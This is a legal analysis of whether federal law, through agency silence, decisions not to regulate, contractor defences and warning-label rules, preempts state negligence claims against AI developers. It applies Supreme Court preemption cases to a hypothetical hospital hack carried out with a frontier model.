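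*Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) makes it harder to infer preemption from what federal officials wanted. A company that wanted to mine uranium on private land in Virginia argued that the state's ban on such mining frustrated the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. According to Justia, the federal nuclear regulator's powers begin only after uranium leaves the ground. In the lead opinion, which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen quotes, Justice Neil Gorsuch refused to place "abstract and unenacted legislative desires above state law".

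SCOTUSblog's *Kansas v. Garcia* summarises a five-to-four ruling from 2020. Kansas had convicted three unauthorised immigrants of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms, and they argued that federal immigration law left the matter to federal officials. In the extract published by the John Locke Foundation (2020), Justice Samuel Alito answers that federal officials' "criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences" are not laws.

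### The argument applied to federal AI bodies

Put together, these decisions give the patients an answer to each version of the developer's defence.

1. A federal body with no power over developers cannot displace state law by staying silent. CAISI, the NSA and the Super Intelligence Force cannot write safety rules for developers, so they cannot have decided against writing one. The developer could reply that Congress had expressly shut the FCC out of in-state service, whereas it has simply not addressed AI. That distinction should not help, because Brennan's reasoning was that an agency has no power until Congress confers it. The point holds only while the law stays as it is. If Congress let CAISI make rules, the developer would have an agency whose silence might count for something.

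2. An agency that does have some power, but has issued nothing on the hazard, has left nothing for a verdict to contradict. The Federal Trade Commission is the likeliest example, since it might be able to treat a reckless release as an unfair practice. *Myrick* supports the patients here, though incompletely. Trucks had no braking standard because a court had suspended it, and Thomas stressed that officials had not themselves chosen to leave brakes unregulated. The Commerce Department raises a different difficulty, because its order against Fable 5 had legal force. Suppose it had let that model return on condition that Anthropic add particular safeguards. Anthropic could then argue that a jury may not demand different ones. It would be relying on what the department did, however, and a developer of some other model could not borrow the argument.

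3. A considered refusal to regulate does not bar a suit unless the agency also decided that the states should stay out. No federal body has recorded such a decision about hacking by frontier models. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have told the government about test results without requiring any safeguards, and its abandonment proves little about what the department thought of safeguards. This is where *Sprietsma* matters most, and where the patients are most exposed to a change of facts. In 2002 the government told the Court that its agency's decision preempted nothing. An administration that campaigns against state AI laws might file a brief for the developer. It would have some explaining to do, since its own legislative framework of March 2026 would let states enforce generally applicable laws against developers, and negligence is about as generally applicable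 as law gets.

4. The president's preference for light regulation is not federal law. The December 2025 order calls for a "minimally burdensome" policy, which a developer might present as a purpose that a verdict would frustrate. Gorsuch's opinion in *Virginia Uranium* is the most quotable reply, but only Justices Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh joined it, as SCOTUSblog's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* records. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) saw in it a sign that Thomas's opposition to obstacle preemption might be gaining support, which is some way short of a holding. *Garcia* did command a majority, but it concerned criminal law, and federal authorities had helped with all three cases. *Isla Petroleum* is the safer authority. No justice dissented from it, and it involved a preference for free markets much like the one in the order.

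5. Even if a court held that federal law occupied the whole subject of frontier AI safety, damages claims could survive, as they did at the plutonium plant. The patients do not need this point while federal law on frontier models is so thin, and it is the least secure of the five. White relied on decades of nuclear legislation in which Congress had assumed that victims could sue, and AI has no such history. He left room for preemption where a particular award conflicts with federal law. Nor does *Silkwood* protect a claim that an express clause displaces, as John Durnell found when the Court held his Roundup claim preempted.

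### If an AI statute had no savings clause

The developer's lawyer would object that the Boat Safety Act has a savings clause preserving common-law liability, so *Sprietsma* may not apply to an AI statute without one. The objection has some support in the record. Olson repeatedly mentioned the clause and argued that, in light of it, Nelson's letter was "too thin a reed" to support preemption. The Court also relied on the clause when it held that the Act did not expressly bar the suit.

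When Stevens explained why the Coast Guard's decision had no preemptive effect, he relied on the fact that it had changed nothing, on Nelson's reasons for it, and on the Coast Guard's own understanding of it, rather than on the savings clause. A court could consider all three under a statute with no savings clause. Thomas expressly set the savings clause aside in *Myrick* because, without a federal standard, he did not need it. The oil companies in *Isla Petroleum* lost even though their statute contained a preemption clause, because that clause covered only conflicts with actual federal rules.

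The wording of the preemption clause matters more. In his brief, Olson conceded that the Coast Guard's silence did bar some state law. The Boat Safety Act forbids state regulations that are not identical to a federal one. On Olson's reading, a state legislature therefore could not require propeller guards if no federal regulation did, whatever the Coast Guard's reasons for inaction. Polson disagrees and thinks the Court's opinion leaves states free to require them. But in the passage he relies on, the Court rejects the idea that the 1990 decision worked as a ban, without settling what the preemption clause does by itself. The government had read the clause Olson's way from the start. The day after the Act became law in 1971, the Secretary of Transportation exempted existing state boating rules, assuming the clause would otherwise displace them before any federal rule existed.

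Congress could do the same for AI by barring any state "requirement" for frontier models that was not identical to a federal one, with no savings clause. Courts usually read "requirement" to include common-law duties. If the regulator then did nothing, the stroke patient's claim would probably fail, because no federal requirement would match the duty she alleged. *Isla Petroleum* would not help her, because this statute would contain the preemptive text that the oil companies lacked. Her claim would have the best chance of surviving if Congress included a savings clause.

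## The argument that a decision not to regulate can bar state claims

A developer's lawyer would start with an argument that *Sprietsma* left open, since Stevens accepted that a federal agency can keep states out of a subject by deciding that nobody should regulate it. An agency with the power to require a safeguard has to weigh its cost and the harm it might do, and sometimes it will conclude that a requirement would make things worse. If juries could then impose the same safeguard through damages awards, the agency's judgement would prevail only when it favoured regulation. Three older cases support this argument, although in two of them state law survived at least in part.

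### Refusals that amount to rulings

For a time in the 1940s the National Labor Relations Board, which decides which groups of workers may bargain together, refused to approve unions of foremen. It accepted that it had power over foremen but thought that approving their unions at that time would obstruct the purposes of the federal labour statute. Foremen at two steel companies turned to New York's own labour board, which worked under a very similar state statute and accepted their petitions. The companies objected, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bethlehem Steel Co. v. New York State Labor Relations Board* (1947).

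Justice Robert Jackson wrote that states may usually act until an agency makes the rules that Congress has authorised, and may also regulate a distinct part of a subject that the agency has left alone. But they must stay out when federal officials' choice not to act amounts to "a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate". The Board's refusal to approve foremen's unions was such a ruling, because the Board had already exercised its power over other workers at the same companies and had explained the refusal as a use of its discretion. New York argued that it should be free to act until the Board had ruled on these particular foremen. Jackson replied that the second board to act could only duplicate the first or contradict it, and that a board's authority over a question cannot depend on which answer it gives.

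This decision is about the strongest authority an AI developer has. New York lost even though the federal Board was again supporting foremen's unions by the time the Court ruled. Jackson left open what would happen if the Board declined cases "for budgetary or other reasons". An AI agency that ignored hacking because it employed only six engineers would fall within that reservation. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing separately for three justices, would have let a considered refusal bind the state, but he feared that Jackson's opinion would shut states out even where the Board wanted to share the work with them.

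The tanker case of 1978 went partly the other way. Washington State had passed a law to prevent oil spills in Puget Sound. It banned tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity, and required those between 40,000 and 125,000 tons to have either design features such as double bottoms and twin propellers or a tug escort. A federal statute gave the Secretary of Transportation power over both tanker design and local vessel traffic, which the Coast Guard exercised on the Secretary's behalf. Atlantic Richfield, which ran a refinery on the Sound, sued the day the Washington law took effect.

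In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the state's tanker design rules because Congress had wanted uniform national standards that other countries might adopt. It also struck down the state's ban on the largest tankers. The Coast Guard had considered tanker size and chosen a milder local rule that let only one 70,000-ton vessel at a time through a narrow strait, with a lower limit in bad weather. The statute also let states exceed federal safety standards only for structures, not for vessels. Justice Byron White added that he would have hesitated to uphold the ban even without that provision, because the Secretary's failure to ban the largest tankers amounted to the kind of ruling Jackson had described.

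Washington kept its tug rule because White found that the Secretary had neither issued a tug rule nor "decided that no such requirement should be imposed at all". The Coast Guard had announced that it was considering tug rules and, according to the oil companies, had ordered escorts for some gas carriers. Neither step showed that federal officials had decided whether to require tugs for oil tankers.

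Federal action on AI looks much more like the Coast Guard's record on tugs than its record on tanker size. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 resembles the gas-carrier escorts because it was a single intervention that did not settle what safeguards models in general should have.

A developer would most want to quote the Supreme Court's *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983). Justice Brennan wrote that a federal decision to forgo regulation may imply "an authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated", and that in that case it "would have as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate".

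Arkansas still won the case. Its utility regulator had claimed control over the wholesale rates of a rural power cooperative. In 1967 the Federal Power Commission had ruled that it had no jurisdiction over such cooperatives because it read the statutes as giving that role to the Rural Electrification Administration. The commission had not decided that the cooperatives should go unregulated, and it had urged Congress to let it regulate some of their activities. The Rural Electrification Administration lent the cooperatives money and told them to get state approval for rate changes where a state required it. Some of its officials had disliked state regulation, but Brennan wrote that their opinions were not enough to preempt it. He added that if the agency later changed its policy and, as its statute allowed, announced that state rate regulation conflicted with it, Arkansas would have to give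 way.

So Brennan's sentence was dictum, meaning that it did not decide the case and later courts may follow it but need not. Scalia later confined it to inaction that forms part of a wider federal scheme. That reading fits the two cases in which states lost, since the Labor Board was already supervising the steel companies' labour relations and the Coast Guard was already directing traffic in Puget Sound.

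### The airbag case

None of those cases involved an injured person's claim for damages. A developer facing such a claim would turn to *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal safety rule preempted a tort suit even though the statute authorizing the rule contained a savings clause.

Alexis Geier was injured in a crash while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia tort law, arguing that the company was negligent in not installing a driver's airbag.

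The federal rule on airbags had a long and troubled history. The Department of Transportation required seat belts in 1967, but many people did not wear them. In 1970 it began to require passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect occupants without any action on their part. The department then allowed manufacturers to meet the standard with a device that prevented a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. The public disliked the device so much that Congress soon barred the department from accepting it.

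With that episode in mind, the department wrote a cautious standard in 1984. Manufacturers had to fit passive restraints to only 10 per cent of their new cars at first, and they could choose which kind. The department considered requiring airbags in every car but decided against it because airbags could injure children and other people sitting out of position, owners might not replace such expensive devices after a crash, and a mandate might provoke another public revolt. A mix of devices would show which ones worked best and give the industry time to develop something cheaper and safer.

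Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five justices, first addressed the savings clause, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". The statute also forbids states to set a safety "standard" that differs from the federal one, and a court might have read "standard" to include tort duties. Because of the savings clause, Breyer read the word as covering only state statutes and regulations, so the statute did not expressly preempt Geier's claim.

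But he held that the clause did not affect implied preemption. He read it as stopping a manufacturer from arguing that compliance with the federal standard is by itself a complete defence. That protects plaintiffs when the federal standard is only a minimum, but not when a verdict would actually conflict with the standard. The Court had often refused to read savings clauses broadly enough to upset a federal regulatory scheme.

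Breyer thought Geier's claim did conflict with the federal rule. In a passage that Mayer Brown (2022) quotes, he wrote that the duty she asserted would have required airbags in every 1987 car connected with the District of Columbia. The federal rule then required passive restraints of any sort in only a tenth of a manufacturer's national fleet. A verdict for Geier would have replaced the mix of devices with airbags alone, and the gradual phase-in with an immediate duty. It might also have made states less likely to pass laws requiring seat belt use. The federal government told the Court that suits like hers would obstruct the department's objectives, and Breyer gave that view weight.

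Stevens wrote for the four dissenting justices. He thought that a "standard" meant an objective rule made by a legislature or an agency, so the preemption clause did not cover tort suits. He regarded the federal phase-in as a minimum that an airbag verdict would not undermine. He also objected to finding preemption in an agency's commentary and its lawyers' briefs when the rule's text did not provide for it, and worried about judges "running amok" with a "potentially boundless" doctrine.

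*Geier* is the developer's best tort precedent, but it involved a regulation rather than a decision not to regulate. The Department of Transportation had issued a binding rule that deliberately let Honda omit airbags.

### The seat belt case that narrowed it

For a decade, some courts read *Geier* to mean that a federal standard offering manufacturers a choice barred any suit that would take that choice away. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011).

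In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Delbert and Alexa Williamson were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. Thanh Williamson, who sat in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt, died. The California courts dismissed the family's suit because a later version of the standard from *Geier* let manufacturers install either type of belt in that seat.

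All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Breyer, again writing for the Court, concluded that giving manufacturers a choice had not been a significant objective of the rule. When the department made the rule in 1989, it believed that lap-and-shoulder belts were safer, expected the public to accept them, and did not seek a mix of belt types. It was somewhat concerned that a belt stretched across the aisle would obstruct passengers behind, but it encouraged manufacturers to design around the problem. It left the choice open mainly because lap-and-shoulder belts cost more to fit in inner seats than beside the doors.

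Breyer held that a judgement about cost-effectiveness does not by itself show that an agency meant to forbid tort suits. Perhaps most federal safety rules involve such a judgement, and if each one implied a bar, every federal standard would become a maximum. He accepted that an agency could base a decision to preempt on cost, but found no sign that this one had. As in *Geier*, the Court gave weight to the government's view, and this time the government said the suit could go ahead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that a court should look for a link between the agency's objective and the need for manufacturers to have a choice.

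Thomas agreed with the result but thought the method absurd. He wrote that the two choices looked the same in the text of the standard, and that the cases came out differently only because the majority had guessed how strongly regulators felt about each. He refused to give legal force to the "unenacted hopes and dreams" of the Department of Transportation. His complaint has some merit, and it should worry developers as much as plaintiffs, because the outcome depends on how a judge reads an old administrative record.

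Under *Williamson*, the effect of an agency's decision not to regulate AI would depend on its reasons. If the agency declined to require identity checks because they would cost too much, the hospital patients could still sue over the lack of checks. If it declined because nobody yet knows which safeguards work, and it wanted developers to try several and compare the results, the developer would have a record close to the one in the airbag case. An AI agency could fairly naturally make the second finding, since safeguards for frontier models are new and imperfect.

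### The national security route

A developer might also try a defence that does not depend on any regulator's decision. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), which the Supreme Court reconsidered in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026).

In *Boyle*, a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward. No federal statute expressly barred the suit, but the Court reasoned that government equipment purchases involve "uniquely federal" interests, and that a state duty contrary to the contract would conflict with them. The federal government is immune from suits over discretionary choices such as the design of a helicopter.

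The Court therefore protected contractors only if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The protection would generally not cover a stock model, or a defect in a feature the specifications did not address. In the opinion's example, the government orders an air conditioner by cooling capacity alone, and the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

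*Hencely* arose from a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in November 2016. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services there. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him, and the explosion fractured Hencely's skull and injured his brain. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise Nayeb as its contract required, and had let him take tools he did not need for his job, which he used to make the bomb. Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. A federal appeals court ruled that federal law barred the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command, even if Fluor had disobeyed its instructions.

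The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 22 April 2026 by six votes to three. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue, and nobody had told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Working for the government does not confer immunity either. During the Second World War, the Court let Pennsylvania apply its milk-price rules to a dairy that supplied an army base. Congress can protect contractors by statute, as it has for those in the atomic weapons testing programme. The Court ruled against Fluor even though the government had argued for a broad bar, so a supportive federal brief would not be enough to protect an AI developer.

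Government testing would give a developer very little protection under *Hencely*. The military had interviewed Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him for work, but that did not protect Fluor from a claim about how it supervised him. A developer whose model CAISI or the NSA tested without objection would have even less protection, because neither body can approve or forbid a release. The developer would still have chosen its own safeguards and release date.

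A sale to the government would help the developer only if the government had specified the feature that caused the harm. A federal department that subscribes to the same model as the public has bought a stock model. Suppose the NSA commissioned a version for testing its own networks, and the contract listed the refusals that the developer had to remove. The developer would probably have a *Boyle* defence against someone harmed by the agency's use of that version, if it had told the agency about the dangers it knew of. It would not have that defence against the hospital patients, because the criminals used the public version. If the criminals had stolen the NSA's version, the defence might cover a claim that the model should have refused to help them. It would be much less likely to cover a claim that the developer had guarded the model carelessly, which is close to what Hencely alleged against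 Fluor.

Justice Alito's dissent argues more broadly that the Constitution gives war and foreign affairs exclusively to the federal government, so state tort law cannot interfere there even when no statute bars it. In those areas, he wrote, courts do not apply the presumption against preemption, and a less sharp conflict than usual can displace state law. A developer would argue that models able to attack computer networks belong in the same category, and would cite the classified tests and the export order. But only three justices supported Alito's argument, and he limited it to claims intertwined with decisions about how to fight a war. The release of a commercial product, followed by a crime against a civilian hospital, differs greatly from the facts at Bagram.

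Alito's practical worry applies better to AI. He expected the litigants to demand sensitive documents and question officers about security policy, which might force the government to invoke the state-secrets privilege. In the hospital case, a developer might want the government's classified results to show that its model had seemed no more dangerous than its competitors'. A claim of privilege could keep that evidence out and complicate the trial, but it would not preempt the state claim.

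### What a developer would have to show

A developer's argument might be strongest in the following hypothetical case. Congress gives CAISI the power to make safety rules for frontier models. CAISI proposes to require identity checks before anyone can use a model's strongest hacking abilities, and invites public comment. It then finds that the checks would shut out volunteers who maintain widely used software and push other users towards foreign models with no safeguards. It concludes that safety depends on developers trying different safeguards and reporting the results, and that a state duty to adopt any particular safeguard would defeat the purpose of letting them do so. It publishes a final decision not to require the checks, and the government later defends that decision in court.

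The stroke patient's claim that the developer should have checked its users' identities would then be at serious risk of preemption. The developer could cite *Bethlehem Steel* on the federal refusal to regulate, the tanker-size ruling to argue that a mild federal policy can displace a strict state one, and *Geier* on the value of variety. A savings clause in the statute might not protect her claim, since *Geier* held that such a clause leaves implied preemption in place. To defeat this defence reliably, Congress would have to rule out implied preemption in the clause as well.

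Even on that record, the developer would be asking for something new. The state officials who lost in *Bethlehem Steel* and *Ray* were running regulatory programmes that competed with federal ones, whereas a jury award compensates one person. *Geier* did bar a damages claim, but the department had a binding rule in force. None of these cases held that a refusal to regulate, without related federal rules, barred an injured person's suit. A developer would have a stronger case if CAISI made a rule requiring every developer to adopt at least one of several listed safeguards, because *Geier* would then apply almost directly.

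In December 2026 the developer can cite neither a federal rule nor a federal decision not to regulate. No agency holds the power that CAISI has in the example, and the documents that come closest to a decision against regulation don't support the developer's argument. The June 2026 executive order disclaims licensing authority, which is more like the Federal Power Commission's ruling that it lacked jurisdiction than a judgement that nobody should require a licence. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 opposes a new rulemaking body for AI, but it is a recommendation to Congress and has no more legal force than the officials' opinions that Brennan disregarded.

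The current justices also seem unlikely to extend the doctrine. The majority in *Hencely* quoted *Isla Petroleum* for the rule that preemption must rest on a constitutional text or a federal statute. Alito's dissent accepted that a "brooding federal interest" is not enough, although he thought the Constitution's structure could provide the basis for preemption that the majority found missing.

Even if the regulatory record fully supported the developer, the federal decision would bar only the claims that conflicted with it. Geier lost because she argued that Honda should have installed an airbag. The ruling would not have stopped her from suing over a seat belt that broke in the crash. Similarly, a federal decision not to require identity checks would not bar a claim that the developer's monitoring system had been broken for a month when the criminals started work, or that the company released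 the model after its tests had shown the safeguards failing.

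## How failure-to-warn claims differ from claims about design and release

The hospital patients could accuse the developer of failing to warn about what its model could do, of building it with weak safeguards, or of releasing it at all. Federal law can displace one of these claims without displacing the others. Warning claims differ because regulators often control the exact words a manufacturer may print. A court may decide that a manufacturer could not have obeyed a state duty to add a sentence if it needed the regulator's permission to do so. The regulator's silence gives little protection to a manufacturer that could have added the sentence by itself.

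### Drug labels

On 7 April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to her clinic in Vermont with a migraine. The staff treated her nausea with Phenergan, a drug that causes irreversible gangrene if it gets into an artery. A physician assistant injected it by IV push, straight into the vein, instead of using a slow saline drip. Some of it reached an artery, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. The label warned about arterial injection but not specifically about IV push. A jury put her damages at $7.4 million.

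In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, Levine's failure-to-warn verdict against Wyeth, the manufacturer of the drug Phenergan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the text of a new drug's label, and it had approved Phenergan's more than once since 1955. Wyeth argued that federal law therefore prevented it from strengthening the warning. Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that an FDA regulation lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for approval, and that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. Wyeth had known since 1967 that an injection could lead to the loss of a limb, and Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 such cases before hers. The FDA could have rejected a stronger warning afterwards, but the Court required "clear evidence" that it would have done so.

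Wyeth's dealings with the FDA show that an agency's silence proves little. In 1987 the FDA suggested different warnings about arterial injection, and the next year Wyeth submitted a label that included them. The FDA did not respond. In 1996 it told Wyeth to keep its existing wording, without mentioning the 1988 label. The trial judge found that neither the company nor the agency had given more than "passing attention" to the choice between IV push and IV drip, so the record contained no FDA refusal that Wyeth could rely on.

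Wyeth also argued that a jury should not second-guess an expert agency. It cited a statement the FDA attached to a 2006 regulation, which declared that the agency's approval of a label set both a floor and a ceiling for a drug's warnings. Stevens gave the statement no weight because the FDA had said in 2000 that the regulation would not preempt state law, then reversed itself without inviting comment or explaining how state suits had interfered with its work. If CAISI or the Federal Trade Commission simply announced that state suits interfered with federal AI policy, a court could disregard the announcement for the same reasons.

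Two years later, in *Pliva v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide for digestive problems and developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. Federal rules require a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so the manufacturers could not strengthen the warning themselves. Justice Thomas wrote for a five-to-four majority that federal law barred the women's claims.

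Mensing and Demahy argued that the generic drug makers could have asked the FDA to arrange a better label. According to Justia's *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), Justice Thomas answered that state law required a safer label, not a conversation with the FDA about one. A company that needs the government's "special permission and assistance" to satisfy a state duty cannot satisfy it independently. The ABA Journal's *Patients Injured by Generic Drugs Can't Sue over Labels, Supreme Court Says* reports that Thomas conceded the distinction from *Wyeth* would look odd to the two women, since a patient's right to sue now depended on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

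*Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013) extended the rule to some design claims. Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic anti-inflammatory drug, for shoulder pain and had a reaction that destroyed the skin on more than half her body and left her nearly blind. Her warning claim failed before trial because her doctor had not read the label, but a New Hampshire jury awarded her about $21 million on the theory that the drug's design was unreasonably dangerous. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules generic drug design defect claims preempted by federal law* (2013) reports that the justices ruled against her 5–4.

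Justice Alito reasoned that the manufacturer could not lawfully make the drug safer. It could not change the active ingredient of a generic drug, so it could have met its state duty only by strengthening the label, which it could not do under *Mensing*. The appeals court had argued that the company could comply with both state and federal law by not selling sulindac. Alito rejected this argument because a company can always avoid a conflict by leaving the market, so accepting it would mean that impossibility preemption never applies.

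*Bartlett* would be of little help to a developer today. A drug company cannot alter its molecule, but a developer that controls access to its model can add an identity check or a stricter filter at any time. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall them, so a claim against it would have to concern the decision to publish. The claim that a developer should never have released its model resembles the argument that Alito rejected, since it would require the company not to sell. But he rejected that argument as a way around a conflict between state and federal duties, and no federal duty conflicts with holding a model back.

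### When the agency says no

*Wyeth* left open what counts as clear evidence that an agency would have refused a warning. A later case answered that question, after more than 500 people sued over Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug that may cause a rare fracture of the thigh bone. In 2008 the manufacturer, Merck, asked the FDA to approve a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA refused because that term might not describe the fractures doctors were reporting, and it invited Merck to try again. Merck instead withdrew the request, and the label carried no warning about the thigh-bone fractures until 2011, after the FDA had ordered one.

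Merck argued that the refusal proved the FDA would have rejected any such warning. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), all nine justices agreed that a judge, not a jury, must decide whether the agency ruled the warning out. Justice Breyer, writing for six of them, said the manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. The FDA must also have refused by using a power Congress gave it, such as by issuing a rule, formally rejecting the warning or taking some other action with the force of law.

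Alito's separate opinion, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined, contains a passage more useful to an AI developer. Since 2007 a statute has required the FDA to start a label change when it learns of a risk that it decides the label should mention. Alito wrote that if the FDA receives information about a new risk, considers it and does nothing, the logical conclusion is that it found no change justified. On this reasoning an agency could bar a claim without writing to the manufacturer. Alito came about as close as any recent justice has to treating an agency's inaction as a decision, but his inference depends on a statute that obliges the agency to act, and no statute obliges a federal body to correct what AI developers publish. Thomas, who joined Breyer's opinion, thought that even the FDA's letter to Merck was too tentative to count as law.

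### Pesticide labels

The pesticide statute has a clause that bars states from imposing labelling requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones. Prescription drugs have no equivalent clause. The pesticide clause has come before the Supreme Court twice.

In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers claimed Dow should have warned them that its weedkiller would stunt crops in their type of soil. Justice Stevens, writing for seven justices, held that the federal pesticide statute's preemption clause allows state labeling duties that match federal ones. The statute already prohibits the sale of a "misbranded" pesticide, which includes one whose label lacks a warning needed to protect health or the environment. A state may let injured people claim damages for breach of an equivalent duty. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to compare the Texas and federal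 duties.

For two decades, this "parallel requirements" rule allowed lawsuits over pesticide warnings to proceed. Almost every court that considered whether Roundup should have carried a cancer warning let the claim go forward, reasoning that state law, such as Missouri's, and the federal statute both required adequate warnings. One federal appeals court disagreed in 2024, and the Supreme Court sided with it in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

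Kavanaugh thought that the other courts had compared the duties at "far too high a level of generality". Before it registers a pesticide, the EPA must determine that the label contains every necessary warning. Its regulations then require the manufacturer to use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change. Kavanaugh concluded that the approved label is therefore itself a federal requirement, and that a state duty to add a cancer warning differs from it. He relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court read a nearly identical clause to mean that the FDA's approval of a medical device imposes federal requirements on the device.

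*Durnell* does not overrule *Bates*, but it narrows it considerably. Kavanaugh read *Bates* as a case about effectiveness, which the EPA does not judge. A state can presumably still award damages against a company that leaves off a warning the EPA has required. A plaintiff who wants a safety warning beyond the approved label will lose, even if the federal ban on misbranding would seem to require the same warning. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* infers that the state and federal duties must now be closely equivalent.

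Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the majority had made the EPA's approval conclusive when Congress had not. The statute provides that registration is no defence to a misbranding charge and is only initial evidence of compliance. As a counterexample, she noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn users the product could leak on them, then later penalised Monsanto for selling the product with that label. Kavanaugh replied that the provision concerns the EPA's own enforcement, not state suits, and that the law does not usually punish companies for doing what the government required. He also thought the EPA could deal with new evidence, because manufacturers must report it and anyone may petition for a change.

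John Durnell lost because the EPA had acted. It first registered Roundup without a cancer warning in 1974 and kept that position through several reviews, although an appeals court set aside its 2020 decision on the chemical. Kavanaugh stressed that Monsanto was relying on a specific determination about cancer, not on registration alone. He did not say what would happen if the EPA had approved a label without ever considering the risk at issue. In that case, his point about the specific determination would help the injured person, but his reading of the clause would help the manufacturer, which must use the approved label either way.

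The Supreme Court's ruling for Monsanto blocks thousands of state suits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026). Lawyers disagree about which other claims it blocks. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell thinks that claims about design, manufacturing, testing, fraud or warranty may survive, depending on the facts. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision* argues that they should fail too, because *Riegel* barred many such claims about medical devices. The wording of the two preemption clauses supports Bergeson & Campbell's view. The device clause covers any state requirement that relates to safety or effectiveness, while the pesticide clause covers only labelling and packaging. Another part of the pesticide statute lets states restrict sales, so Missouri could ban Roundup even though a Missouri jury cannot require a cancer warning on its label.

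*Durnell* does not change *Wyeth*, because the prescription drug statute has no such clause and the Court did not reach Monsanto's impossibility argument. The decision will matter most for products whose statutes contain similar wording, such as over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics, and for any statute Congress writes for AI.

### Lying to the regulator

If a developer had misled the government about its model, *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) would bar the patients from suing over the lie. In that case, a company wanted to sell bone screws for use in spinal surgery, and the FDA twice refused to clear them. With the help of Buckman, a consulting firm, the company split the device into its parts and obtained clearance for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. Surgeons used the screws in spines anyway. Patients who said the screws had injured them sued Buckman, claiming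 that it had lied to the FDA about the intended use and that the device would not otherwise have reached the market.

All nine justices ruled against the patients, two of them on narrower grounds. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that federal law governs a company's dealings with its federal regulator from start to finish, so the presumption against preemption did not apply. The FDA has its own ways of punishing fraud and must choose when to use them. If applicants also feared state juries, they might send the agency masses of documents it did not want. He distinguished the plutonium case, *Silkwood*, because Karen Silkwood's father had relied on ordinary state tort duties, whereas these patients would have had no claim without the federal disclosure rules.

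If the developer gave CAISI doctored test results before the release, the patients could not sue on the theory that honest results would have led the government to stop the model, which CAISI has no power to do anyway. They could still claim that the developer knew what its model could do and released it carelessly, and offer the real results as proof. Judges disagree about how far a plaintiff may rely on evidence of deceit before the claim becomes one for fraud on the agency. *Buckman* does not obviously apply to a developer that misleads California or Illinois about a safety incident, because that deceives a state agency under state law.

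A developer that relied on *Albrecht* to plead an agency's refusal would still have to show that it had fully informed the agency, so a judge who found that the developer had withheld test results would reject the defence.

### System cards as warnings

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing the tests they ran, the dangerous abilities they found and the safeguards they added. No federal body approves system cards, or the safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require. The developer in the hospital case could have published a blunt warning about its model's hacking ability before or after release without permission. Its defence is weaker than Wyeth's, since Wyeth could at least point to an approved label and an instruction to keep its wording. *Durnell* does not help the developer, because there is no approved document and no preemption clause.

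Classified information is a possible exception. Suppose the NSA's tests show that the model can break into a particular kind of hospital equipment, and the NSA tells the developer but classifies the finding. Publishing it could be a crime, so the developer might argue that federal law made the warning impossible. *Albrecht* would probably limit this defence, because a manufacturer has to show that federal law prohibited "any and all warnings" that would satisfy state law, and this developer could still have warned hospitals in general terms or relied on its own tests. The defence might cover a claim that the developer should have disclosed the classified detail.

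A jury would decide the separate question of whether a system card is an adequate warning. FDA rules sort a drug's risks by likelihood and severity, so that minor ones do not obscure serious ones. Nobody does this for system cards, many of which run to more than a hundred pages of test results written for other researchers. If a developer discloses a hazard on page 140, a jury could reasonably doubt that the disclosure warned anyone.

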